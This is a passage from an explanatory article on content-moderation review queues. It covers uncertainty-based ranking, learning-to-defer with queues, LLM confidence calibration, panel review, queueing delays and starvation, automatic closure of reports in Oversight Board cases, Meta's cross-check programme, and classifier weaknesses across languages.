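|---|---|---|---|---|
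| The model's decision stands (it removes posts above 0.5) | The smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* | 0.1 | 0.5 | The post scored 0.5 |
| The post stays up | *p* | 0.9 | 0.5 | The post scored 0.9 |
| The post stays hidden | 1 − *p* | 0.1 | 0.5 | The post scored 0.5 |

Ranking by uncertainty prevents the most mistakes when the model's decision stands, while ranking by score prevents the most when posts stay up until a person removes them. The last row describes posts held by Reddit's filters. Mistakes in that case are harmless posts that stay hidden, so moderators would prevent the most mistakes by starting with the lowest scores.

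Large platforms mix these defaults. With the earlier example's thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95, a post scored 0.9 stays up while it waits for review. Ranking by uncertainty would put that post behind one scored 0.5, even though the first is nearly twice as likely to break a rule. Uncertainty ranking suits such a platform only if software makes the final decision on posts reviewers don't reach. This arrangement is becoming more common as Meta and others hand decisions to language models.

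### The test on Wikipedia and news comments

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two strategies in a simulation. Researchers at Google Research and Google's Jigsaw unit trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments and then on about a million reader comments from some 50 English-language news sites. The change of source imitates what happens when people start writing about new subjects in new ways. A simulated moderator reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the model's decision stood for the rest.

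A model can be unsure because a comment is ambiguous, or because it has seen nothing like the comment before. An ordinary classifier's score mainly reflects the first kind of uncertainty. The team compared ordinary BERT with four methods that try to capture the second kind too:

- *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one model ten times with random parts switched off.
- A *deep ensemble* averages ten separately trained models.
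- *SNGP* changes the network so that its confidence depends on how closely a comment resembles the training data.
- An *SNGP ensemble* averages several SNGP models.

Each method produces one averaged score, *p*, from which the team computed uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). If half the models in an ensemble score a comment 0.9 and half score it 0.1, the average is 0.5, where *p*(1 − *p*) is highest, so the comment goes to the top of the uncertainty ranking.

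To compare the strategies, Kivlichan and colleagues define *review efficiency* as the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong. It determines how much the moderators add:

*combined accuracy = model accuracy + review fraction × review efficiency*

The equation holds because the simulated moderator is always right, so a review changes the outcome only when the model was wrong. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and people review 5% of the comments. An efficiency of 40% raises combined accuracy to 97%, while 10% raises it only to 95.5%. If the moderators picked comments at random, efficiency would equal the model's error rate of 5%, and combined accuracy would be 95.25%.

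Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments on which moderators correct the model, by more than 30 percentage points. If moderators reviewed 1% of comments, a 30-point gain would mean three more corrections per thousand comments. Ranking by uncertainty also raised the combined system's AUROC by about 0.01. AUROC, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, is the chance that a system scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the Wikipedia comments, even this small AUROC gain was larger than the gain from any change of model.

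Ranking by uncertainty caught more of the models' mistakes than ranking by toxicity only when moderators reviewed a small share of the comments. Ranking by toxicity overtook it at a review fraction of about 15% on the Wikipedia comments and about 2% on the news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that the models raised false alarms more often than they missed toxic comments, so a moderator who works down from the highest scores eventually finds many mistakes. With perfectly calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5, ranking by toxicity would never overtake ranking by uncertainty, because the comments nearest 0.5 would always be the most likely mistakes. The crossover therefore suggests that the models scored some of the comments they flagged too high.

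All the models did much worse on the news comments. Ordinary BERT's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, meaning it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one in 78 of 100 random pairs, down from 97. Yet its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Only about 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia, and a program that labelled every news comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. Combined accuracy can therefore be high even when a system misses many toxic comments. The usefulness of uncertainty for finding the models' mistakes declined less. For ordinary BERT, a measure of this fell only from 0.41 to 0.36.

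The experiment's main limit is that it assumes a moderator who never errs. This probably favours uncertainty ranking, because comments that are ambiguous to a classifier are often hard for people too. If moderators misjudge a share *e* of the comments they review, the last term of the equation becomes *review fraction × (review efficiency − e)*. With *e* at 20%, an efficiency of 40% gives a combined accuracy of 96% instead of 97%. An efficiency of 10% gives 94.5%, which is worse than the model alone.

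Uncertainty ranking also passes over mistakes that the model makes confidently. If the model gives a comment containing a reclaimed slur a toxicity score of 0.97, ranking by toxicity would at least show the comment to a moderator. For platforms where only a moderator can remove content, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest testing a mix of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty items.

### When reviewing one item delays the others

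The equation also leaves out time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, account for it by adding a queue to *learning to defer*, in which an algorithm can pass a decision to a person. Research in that field usually assumes a fixed penalty for deferring and an immediate answer. On a platform, the penalty varies with the length of the queue, because each post that joins makes others wait, and some of them may lose the rest of their audience before anyone reviews them.

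The platform has to make three decisions together: whether a post stays up for now (classification), whether it joins the review queue (admission), and which waiting post a moderator reviews next (scheduling). An admission rule that works in a quiet hour can add more posts than moderators can review in a busy one. The schedule also determines which kinds of post the classifier learns from.

In the paper's simplest example, one post arrives per period and a review takes two periods on average. If every post is sent for review, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, until posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone reviews them. If no post is sent, the moderator has nothing to do. The best policy sends about half of the posts. Fixed thresholds can also leave the moderator with nothing to do, because all the posts in a given period may score outside the range sent for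 review.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called BACID, which admits a post when:

*β × expected loss per period without review × the post's lifetime ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting*

The expected loss is the smaller of the harm expected from leaving the post up and the loss expected from removing it. The constant β determines how readily posts join the queue. Suppose β is 0.1 and posts live for 100 hours. A post with an expected loss of 0.3 per hour joins if no more than three of its type are waiting, because 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3. A post with an expected loss of 0.05 per hour joins only if none are waiting. The rule becomes stricter as the queue grows, without anyone changing a threshold. Scheduling gives priority to the type with the highest product of number waiting and review speed.

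An uncertain post is a poor choice for review when the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed is small. Suppose half the posts of type A do 0.1 units of harm per hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. Of type B, 10% do 5 units of harm per hour and 90% do 1 unit of good. Ranking by uncertainty favours A, because its posts are evenly split. But without review, even with the better default for each type, the platform loses an average of 0.05 units per hour on a type A post and 0.5 on a type B post, so reviewing B is worth ten times as much. Lykouris and Weng show that borderline posts are the best ones to review if every type's harm follows a bell curve with the same spread, but real types of post can differ widely.

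When the platform doesn't yet know how harmful each type of post is, it also has to use reviews to find out. Meta's bandit does this by scoring classifiers optimistically when it has little data on them. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which optimism alone fails. Text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform hasn't reviewed any videos yet. The videos have short lives and arrive when many text posts are already waiting. Because the text queue is always longer, the scheduler keeps choosing text and almost certainly never sends a video to a moderator. Without video reviews to learn from, the algorithm leaves every unreviewed video up. Their solution reserves one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the algorithm can't yet classify with confidence.

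BACID's avoidable loss provably grows with the square root of the longest post lifetime, while the loss from using only people or only software can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. These results come from mathematics and simulations, and the moderators in the model again make no mistakes.

### Can a language model tell when it is wrong?

All of these methods need a usable measure of uncertainty. With an LLM, a platform can use the probability the model assigns to its answer or ask the model to state its confidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested both on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful.

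All six general-purpose LLMs in the main comparison were overconfident, and they made different kinds of mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. A simple correction, *temperature scaling*, reduced each model's calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change how the items ranked by confidence. It therefore helps a platform that compares confidence with a fixed threshold or a cost, but makes no difference to one that reviews the items with the lowest confidence first.

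Sending people the items a model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for every model. Hu averaged this error rate over every possible share of items left to the model. For Gemma-2-9B the average was about 8%, compared with 17% if people reviewed items at random. For OLMo-2-7B it was 25%, compared with 32%, although OLMo was the best calibrated of the five models in the main ranking. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's least confident answers are the wrong ones.

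The models tested are mostly small open ones from 2024 or earlier, and violations are far rarer on real platforms than in the test sets. Some newer models also provide less information about their confidence. For GPT-5.4-mini, Hu could record only the stated confidence, because OpenAI's interface hides the probabilities.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, simpler model to predict whether an LLM's decision is right. It uses the LLM's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and two extra answers the LLM can give: that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the rule doesn't clearly cover the case. The first answer sends the item to a senior moderator, and the second can prompt a change to the rule. The team, most of whom work at the company Zefr, reports that this method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of uncertainty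 in tests with Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models. The results exclude step-by-step reasoning because it made the LLMs more confident and less well calibrated.

Bachar and colleagues' system sends an item to a person when the LLM's predicted chance of being wrong is above a threshold, which depends on the costs of reviews and mistakes. They estimate the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave, and put the cost of a review at about 64% of that. By ordinary accounting, a review would then save money only if the LLM were more than 64% likely to be wrong. The best threshold in their tests was near 50%, but their cost formula counts the saving from a caught mistake twice, which favours sending more items to people. If another platform decided that missing a threat costs 50 times as much as a review, it should send a person any possible threat on which the LLM has more than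 a 2% chance of being wrong.

### Sending disputed cases to a panel

One moderator's decision settles an item only if other moderators would have made the same decision. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, cite two earlier audits of subreddits that found moderators disagreed on 13% to 23% of comments. Their tool, Venire, adds panel review to Reddit's queue. A model predicts how each moderator on the team would decide, and recommends a panel vote when the moderators are likely to disagree.

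The first test used 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. About 30% of the comments split the raters three to two. Without knowing who had rated a comment, the model predicted whether it would split them with 70% accuracy, about the same as always predicting no split. But its AUROC was 0.69, which means it ranked split comments above the others more often than chance would.

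Koshy and colleagues then simulated the panels. One rater made a first decision, a second rater reviewed the cases sent to a panel, and a third broke any tie. The best strategy sent panels the cases where the first decision differed most from the majority view the model predicted. With just over 30% of cases sent to panels this way, the final decisions matched the majority of all five raters about as often as when every case went to a panel.

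Choosing the cases with the most predicted disagreement for panel review did not improve consistency, because panels do more to correct a lone dissenter than to settle a closely divided case. If five people split three to two, one person drawn at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so 70% of the time. If they split four to one, a panel of three raises the figure from 80% to 100%. Disputed cases may still be worth discussing, since they can show a team that its rule is unclear.

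A second test came closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers judged comments from the moderation log of r/ChangeMyView, a large debating subreddit, against its rule on rudeness and hostility. The model was trained on only 3,280 comments, each with a single decision because real logs rarely hold more than one. This time, the model had to send about 60% of cases to panels to get nearly the same consistency as sending every case to a panel. Since each panel adds one or two reviews, total reviews would rise by 60% to 120%.

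Six moderators from other subreddits then spent about 20 minutes trying Venire on real r/ChangeMyView comments while thinking aloud. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision, but only two considered one because the model predicted a split. Four also took the model's agreement with them as a reason not to start a panel. Most found the tool helpful for learning an unfamiliar community's rules. These were practice decisions in a test queue, so the study can't show whether busy teams would keep voting on each other's cases. In earlier interviews, some moderators worried about the extra work and the delay, and one said that an answer that takes three days hardly matters because the post is gone by then.

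## What happens to the items that wait or are never reviewed?

Items ranked low in a review queue may wait a long time for a decision. Some may never get one because higher-priority items keep arriving, which operations researchers call *starvation*. Software may also close a report or an appeal before any person has looked at it (*automatic closure*). These outcomes can look the same to the user who reported a post, because the post is still up, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

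### Why a little more work can mean a much longer wait

*Turnaround time* is the time from when an item enters the queue to the final decision on it. It depends heavily on *utilisation*, the share of moderators' available time that they spend handling items. High utilisation means the company pays for few idle minutes, but it also makes items wait.

Makhijani and colleagues give an example from QUEST, Facebook's queue simulator. Moderators in Texas reviewed one queue, while moderators in India and the Philippines reviewed two others. The proposal was to move one of those two to Texas. The moderators had 1,660 hours available before and after the move, but their workload rose by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround time increased about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (more than 22 minutes).

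Queueing theory predicts a steep rise like this. In its simplest model, one moderator works through items that arrive at random and take varying times to review:

*average turnaround time = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

If a review takes a minute on average, turnaround is 2 minutes at 50% utilisation, 10 minutes at 90%, 28 minutes at 96.4% and more than four hours at 99.6%. In Facebook's example, the idle share of moderators' time fell from 3.6% to 0.4%, so the model predicts a roughly ninefold rise in turnaround. The simulated rise was smaller, probably in part because many moderators share the queues. An item then waits only until any moderator is free, so more of its turnaround is the review itself, which takes no longer when the queue is long.

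Waits grow this way because items arrive unevenly and moderators can't use the idle time from a quiet period to clear a later burst. If thirty items arrive at once, moderators can clear them only in the time that new arrivals leave free. The move to Texas would have cut that spare time from 59 hours to 7. Suppose the 1,660 hours are the moderators' total time for one week, and an election adds a single batch of 200 hours of work. Moderators would catch up in about three and a half weeks with 59 spare hours a week, but would need more than six months with 7. If the team with 7 spare hours also lost one eight-hour shift every week, it would never catch up, because it would have 1,652 hours for 1,653 hours of work.

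A company may not know that its moderators are so close to the limit of what they can review. Makhijani and colleagues note that moderators' productive hours often don't match their working hours, so Facebook has to estimate the productive hours, for instance from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity. Some items also wait in a queue more than once, which adds to their turnaround time. If no available moderator reads the language of a post, the software transfers it to another queue, and a video that needs repeated checks goes back into its queue after each one.

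### Starvation

Suppose 10,000 items arrive every day and moderators can review 8,000. The formula no longer applies, because the moderators are never idle and the backlog keeps growing. However the queue is ordered, they leave an average of 2,000 items a day unreviewed, and the ranking only determines which ones.

If moderators start with the oldest items, the wait grows for every item. After 30 days the backlog is 60,000 items and a new arrival waits seven and a half days. After a year the backlog is 730,000 items and the wait is about three months. Under strict priority, moderators review the top 8,000 of each day's 10,000 new items and never reach the lowest 2,000, because another 8,000 items that outrank them arrive the next day.

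Strict priority handles the shortage sensibly if the ranking is good and the lowest fifth is nearly harmless. It also makes the platform's statistics look good, because an item that never gets a decision has no turnaround time. The company could report an average of a few minutes while moderators left 2,000 items a day unreviewed.

Whole queues can go unreviewed too. Makhijani and colleagues warn that this happens easily when the moderators who can work on a queue can also work on one with higher priority. Suppose the only moderators who read Portuguese also read Spanish, and the Spanish queue has higher priority and never empties. Nobody then opens the Portuguese queue, however serious its top item is.

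#### Raising priority with age

One remedy is to let an item's priority rise as it waits, which engineers call *ageing*. Facebook considered the following formula for reports that needed a very quick decision:

*p(t) = p_escalate + α × commit(t)*

Here p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an item will need escalation. The function commit(t) increases with the time the item has spent in the queue, and engineers choose α to set how much that time counts. If commit(t) is the number of hours waited and α is 0.05, an item with a p_escalate of 0.1 matches the score of a newly arrived item at 0.9 after 16 hours, because 0.1 + 0.05 × 16 = 0.9. If α is 0.01, this takes 80 hours. If α is zero, age has no effect, and if α is very large, the queue is practically in order of arrival.

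Facebook wanted to decide quickly on the items that needed escalation, but it had also promised to review everything in the queue within a set time. In the simulation, raising α reduced the share of items that missed the deadline but lengthened the wait for escalated items. These plots also have no numbers on the vertical axes, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

Ageing works when there are enough moderators on average but the order leaves some items waiting too long. It doesn't help much with a lasting shortage of moderators. In the example with 10,000 arrivals and 8,000 reviews, hourly ageing with α at 0.05 gives every item its turn eventually, but the backlog grows just as it does in order of arrival. The item at 0.9 has a head start of only 18 hours over one at zero. After a month it would wait more than six days, whereas under strict priority a moderator would have reviewed it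 almost at once.

#### Giving each queue a share

A platform can also guarantee each group of queues a percentage of the reviews. Makhijani and colleagues compared this with strict ranking by simulating 51 queues in one market, divided into segments A, B and C. Most of the items with high review value were in A and C. Strict ranking served A, then B, then C. Under the alternative, a moderator who asked for an item had a 60% chance of getting one from A or C, with A served before C, and a 40% chance of getting one from B.

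The table uses invented numbers to show how the two rules differ. Each day 4,000 items arrive in A, 4,000 in B and 2,000 in C.

| Reviews per day | Rule | Reviewed from A | Reviewed from B | Reviewed from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Strict ranking | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 60:40 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 4,000 | Strict ranking | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 60:40 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 0 |

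With 8,000 reviews, the 60:40 rule moves 800 reviews from B to C, which is a gain if C's items are worth more. With 4,000, it moves 1,600 reviews from A, the top segment, to B. This matches the simulation's result that strict ranking does better only when moderators are scarce. Adding moderators also shortened the wait in segment A much more under strict ranking.

A share protects only the group that receives it. A and C have a single 60% share between them and A comes first, so C still gets nothing in the last row. Fixed shares also go out of date as the mix of items changes, which is why Facebook could adjust them to daily targets or to the amount of work in each segment.

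#### Setting a deadline

Facebook's deadlines are *service level agreements* (SLAs), each of which limits how long the review of a type of item may take. A deadline gives managers a reason to hire people or move them between queues, but it doesn't create any reviews by itself. If 10,000 items arrive each day and moderators review 8,000, a growing number will miss a 24-hour deadline that applies to everything. A moderator who reviews a minor item in its 23rd hour to meet the deadline also leaves a more harmful new one up for longer.

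When the time runs out, the platform can leave the item waiting, carry out the decision it had already made, or close the case. Meta has done each of these in different queues.

### Reports and appeals that software closes

In automatic closure, software records a case as finished without anyone reviewing the item. It can close a report just because the report has low priority, duplicates an earlier one or has waited too long. This differs from a language model clearing a queued item as harmless, because the model has at least assessed the content.

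Some of the best public evidence comes from the Oversight Board, which questions Meta about the history of the posts it reviews. The table covers three of the Board's cases: *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* and *Holocaust Denial*, both decided in January 2024, and an explicit AI-generated image described in the Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*. In all three, Meta reconsidered its decision only after the Board selected the case.

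| Post | User reports | Reports a person reviewed | Appeals | Appeals a person reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish post about transgender people | 12 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Holocaust denial | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AI-generated image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These cases show how reports are closed, but not how often closing them leaves up a post that breaks the rules. The Board chooses a small number of disputed decisions, and users who accept the closing of their report never appeal to the Board.

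#### The Polish post

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile. The Oversight Board interpreted the post as a call for transgender people to kill themselves, which broke Meta's rules on both hate speech and suicide.

Eleven people reported the post over two months. Only two reports reached a moderator, both under the rule on suicide and self-injury. Meta told the Board that its software had closed the first hate-speech report because the post scored low on severity and virality. The software closed the later ones as duplicates. Meta calls this *deduplication* and uses it to keep decisions on the same post consistent. Two of the three appeals were closed the same way. One low priority score therefore led to the closure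 of every hate-speech report, even though no moderator had made a decision on any of them that the later closures could match.

The Oversight Board accepts that deduplication is reasonable on a large platform but says it makes the first decision more important. Users sometimes report a harmless post many times, and without deduplication each report is another chance for a moderator to remove it by mistake. If moderators wrongly remove such a post 5% of the time, five independent reviews raise the risk to about 23%. Rolling Stone India describes an earlier case in which moderators left an Instagram photo up after three user reports and removed it after a fourth. They left a second photo up after two automated flags and removed it after a third. Software closed the two user reports in between.

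Reviewing a post again would be useful when it does break the rules, because another moderator might notice what the first one missed, but this may not have helped the Polish post. Three moderators saw it, two on reports and one on appeal, and all three left it up. Meta attributed this to a strict reading of its internal guidelines, under which an attack on a flag is an attack on a concept and not on people. Moderators could also have acted under the hate-speech rule, since Meta says they have the training and tools to look beyond their own queue. Automatic closure kept most of the reports from reaching moderators, but better guidelines would probably have done more for this post than more reviews.

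The Board also criticised the ranking. It thought that the author's profile could have raised the severity score, and that the number of reports relative to the post's reach was a sign of harm. The post had fewer than 50 reactions, so a dozen reports was a lot. In a score based on virality, a small audience only lowers a post's priority.

#### The Holocaust denial post

The second post, a cartoon meme on Instagram with fewer than 500 views, questioned the number of people murdered in the Holocaust. The user posted it in September 2020, a month before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial, and it was still there in 2023.

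Software handled four of the six reports, either assessing the post as harmless or closing the report. Moderators reviewed the post once before the ban and once in May 2023, when the new rule clearly applied, and left it up both times. The user who reported it in May 2023 then appealed, and software closed the appeal.

Meta attributed the closures to its "COVID-19 automation policies". In 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of moderators at work, Meta began closing certain reports automatically while keeping potentially high-risk ones open. The Oversight Board objected that these policies were still in force in May 2023, shortly after the World Health Organization and the United States had ended their public health emergencies. It asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all of the policies.

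Meta replied in March 2024, in *Holocaust Denial Post*, that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's effect on staffing. It said it had reconfigured the software that closed appeals but kept the old COVID-19 label because changing it would have been technically difficult. Meta conceded that its answers to the Board could have been clearer. The reply corrects the stated reason for the closure and confirms that automatic closure outlasted the emergency. Meta no longer mentions COVID-19 to users and now describes the closure as a standard decision made by its technology.

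#### The 48-hour limit

In the third case, an Instagram account posted a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. The account shared only AI-generated or manipulated images of Indian women, according to the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*. A user reported the image as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within the 48-hour deadline, so software closed it. Software also closed the user's appeal.

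When a platform leaves reported posts up, a time limit like this decides reports in favour of the person who posted whenever there are too few moderators to review them in time. The limit is the same for every report, but the reports that reach it are those that were ranked low or arrived in an understaffed queue. The limit also hides the backlog, since a queue that discards everything older than 48 hours never contains a three-day-old item.

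### Cross-check: waiting while the post stays up

Meta usually removes a post first and considers an appeal afterwards. Under its cross-check programme, it delays removal until further reviews confirm that the post breaks a rule, to avoid wrongful removals that would be especially damaging. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the programme in September 2021, the company asked the Oversight Board for advice on how to choose and prioritise posts for this treatment (Facebook, *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, 2021). The Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in December 2022.

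Cross-check has two parts. One guarantees extra review to accounts on Meta's lists, such as those of politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. The other can apply to anyone's post, and software selects posts for it using factors such as how sensitive the topic is, how many people are likely to see the post and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong.

#### How long the listed accounts' posts stayed up

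Meta told the Board that the final decision on a listed account's post took more than five days on average, rising to about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post was in the queue for 222 days. Meta's target for the first extra review alone was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on severity. Meta's figures come from real moderation, mostly between March 2021 and February 2022.

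The number of steps caused part of the delay. A post could go through as many as five reviews before Meta acted on it, including the one that first identified it as a violation. If any reviewer found the post acceptable, the process ended and the post stayed up. If each extra reviewer had a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a post that broke the rules, 19% of such posts would escape removal after two extra reviews and 34% after four. The procedure therefore favoured leaving posts up, even when nobody intended to favour the author. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred this kind of mistake for cross-checked posts because of "the perception of censorship".

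All this time the posts remained fully visible, and users could like and share them. In the best-known example, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and was viewed 56 million times across Facebook and Instagram, according to an internal review that the *Guardian* reported. Meta blamed a backlog. It also told the Board that most views happen when content is fresh, so a removal after five days, let alone 12, comes after most of the views.

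The extra reviews prevented many mistakes. In different periods, reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of the first decisions on listed accounts' posts. At 90%, cross-check saves nine acceptable posts for every violation it leaves up longer, but at 30% it saves three for every seven violations. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for failing to show that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. A high reversal rate doesn't show that they were, since the reversals themselves may be wrong.

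#### How the lists starved the other queue

The same regional teams reviewed both kinds of post, and they had to handle the listed accounts first. Posts selected by the software got only the teams' leftover time and some help from outside contractors. This gave one queue strict priority over another that shared its moderators, and it had the result that Makhijani and colleagues warn of.

If nobody reviewed one of these posts within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta carried out the original decision, which usually meant removing the post or covering it with a warning. Moderators reversed about 80% of the original decisions they reviewed from this queue in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The unreviewed decisions were probably wrong less often, because the software ranked posts partly by the chance of a mistake, so moderators saw the most likely mistakes first. The Board still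 considered it highly likely that Meta was wrongly penalising a significant number of posts.

The time limit meant that neither a violating post nor a harmless one got a second review. The violating post stayed up for days while it waited, and the harmless one later came down. The Board pointed out that more moderators could have done more of these reviews, and that Meta had chosen to guarantee second reviews only to the accounts on its lists.

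#### What Meta has changed

In its published replies to the Board, Meta agreed to stop running cross-check with a backlog and to set review deadlines, with plans for sudden surges. It said it already removed some extremely severe content and made some other harmful content less visible pending extra review, and would explore further options. It also said it would explore a time limit for listed accounts, similar to the general queue's, so that the earlier decision would take effect if volumes spiked. That would prevent another wait of 222 days, but more decisions would go without a second review.

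Meta conceded less on the order of the two queues. The Board had asked it to stop reviewing posts from the lists first and the general queue only when it had spare capacity. Meta committed only to exploring whether reviewers in both queues could apply all of its rules. It added that the software already selected the vast majority of cross-checked posts.

According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog in the queues for listed accounts. For 90% of the items created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% lower than in the second half of 2022. A cut of that size would turn five days into about five hours. But Meta hasn't said what baseline, in hours, the 96% is measured from, and the figure leaves out a tenth of the items, which may well include the slowest.

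Later changes have concerned accuracy more than speed. In March 2025 the teams that run cross-check asked the Board how to extend the program to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* mentions that the Board also advised them on making better use of a system called Dynamic-Multi Review to reduce wrongful removals. Covering more users would spread the protection more fairly, but it would also add work to queues that Meta had only recently cleared, and the waits could return unless the company adds reviewers.

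### The case for closing some items unseen

Platforms argue that they can't have a person review every report and appeal, and the available figures support them. Lykouris and Weng cite 60 billion posts a month on Facebook in the second quarter of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, which is 4 million posts per reviewer each month. When the Board began its work on cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on content. If all 15,000 reviewers worked eight hours every day and completed one review a minute, they could check 7.2 million of those decisions a day, or about one in 14.

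Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes the problem as a trade-off between removing violations quickly and avoiding wrongful removals. Each additional review done to protect an author takes time from the first review of other content. Closing a low-priority report frees a moderator for a more serious one and gives the user an outcome to appeal, which they would not have if the report waited forever. In the case of the AI-generated image, the user reached the Board only after software had closed both the report and the appeal.

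This is a good argument for closing some items, but it doesn't establish how many. The company chooses how many moderators to have, as the Board observed about cross-check. Closing items has also mattered more since January 2025, when Meta began to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. If software closes the only report on such a post, the post may never reach a moderator.

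A shortage of moderators also doesn't explain why users are told so little about what happened. The message Meta describes, about a standard decision by its technology, would be true whether software had assessed the post and found it harmless or had closed the appeal because nobody had time to read it.

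## How does the ranking itself go wrong?

A platform has to rank items by quantities it doesn't know. It estimates the probability of a violation and the number of future views, takes the category from a classifier or from the user who reported the item, and chooses the severity weights. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, one estimate that is too low can push an item far down the queue even if all the others are right.

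### Weak classifiers in some languages

In the earlier three-item example, B was a widely viewed post with a 0.3 probability of a serious violation, and reviewing it first kept the total harm to 112.75 units. Suppose B is in a language that the classifier handles badly, so the classifier gives it a probability of 0.01 instead. Its estimated harm per minute falls from 50 to about 1.7. Dividing that by its two-minute review time gives B a ranking score of 0.8, compared with 6 for A and 1.5 for C. Moderators now review A, C and then B, and the total harm rises to 178.75 units, the same as under the ranking by probability alone, even though the platform had the right severity and view count for B.

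Smaller errors do less damage. B stays in first place at any score above 0.072 and falls to last only below 0.018, so it still ranks first if the classifier understates its probability by a factor of four. But on a platform with the lower threshold of 0.10 described earlier, a post with either of those scores would enter the queue only if a user reported it.

Real classifiers do differ this much in usefulness between languages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) evaluated the best available classifier for each of eight languages, using 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers had labelled. The classifiers performed particularly poorly on the non-European languages, and worse on English than on several other European languages.

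The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator working through that top 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. The moderator would reach the other half of the hateful tweets later, if at all.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and by engagement in the first ten minutes. About 1,000 moderators could prevent a large share of users' exposure to hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many to achieve a comparable result. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, English, French and German users saw meaningfully less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Languages also differed in tweet volume and staffing, so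 weak classifiers can't fully explain these gaps. Twitter's actual removals showed no detectable difference between languages, but with only 30 to 180 hateful tweets per language, the test could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points.

Part of the disadvantage can arise before the classifier processes a post. Language models split text into fragments called word pieces, and some languages need many more pieces than others to say the same thing. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, cite a comparison in which the length of the same text differed by up to fifteen times between some languages. They rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos that accepts at most 64 word pieces of speech and on-screen text per clip. This limit let through a significantly smaller share of the text in Vietnamese clips than in English ones. The difference came from how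 the software splits Vietnamese, not from how much the speakers said.

The audit found no significant gap between language groups in the classifier's final decisions, but it had too little data to settle the question. The largest gap in false positives was between harmless clips with no identifiable language, where the classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12, and harmless English clips, where it wrongly flagged 4 of 46. The audit shows how an ordinary engineering limit can put a language at a disadvantage, but not that the limit changed any decisions.

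Classifiers can also score harmless posts too high. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study based on interviews with 22 experts on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, cites both kinds of failure, with companies repeatedly leaving up ethnic hate speech in Swahili and wrongly removing Tamil news articles as dangerous speech. In a queue, scoring a violation too low delays its review, while scoring a harmless post too high takes up moderators' time.

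Dialects raise the same problem within a language. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites research finding that features of African American English correlate more strongly with hate speech than features of "White-Aligned" English do. A classifier that learns this association will push harmless posts in the dialect up the queue. Posts that mix languages are harder to assess because, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most safety evaluations don't include any.

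### Scores that are right separately and wrong together

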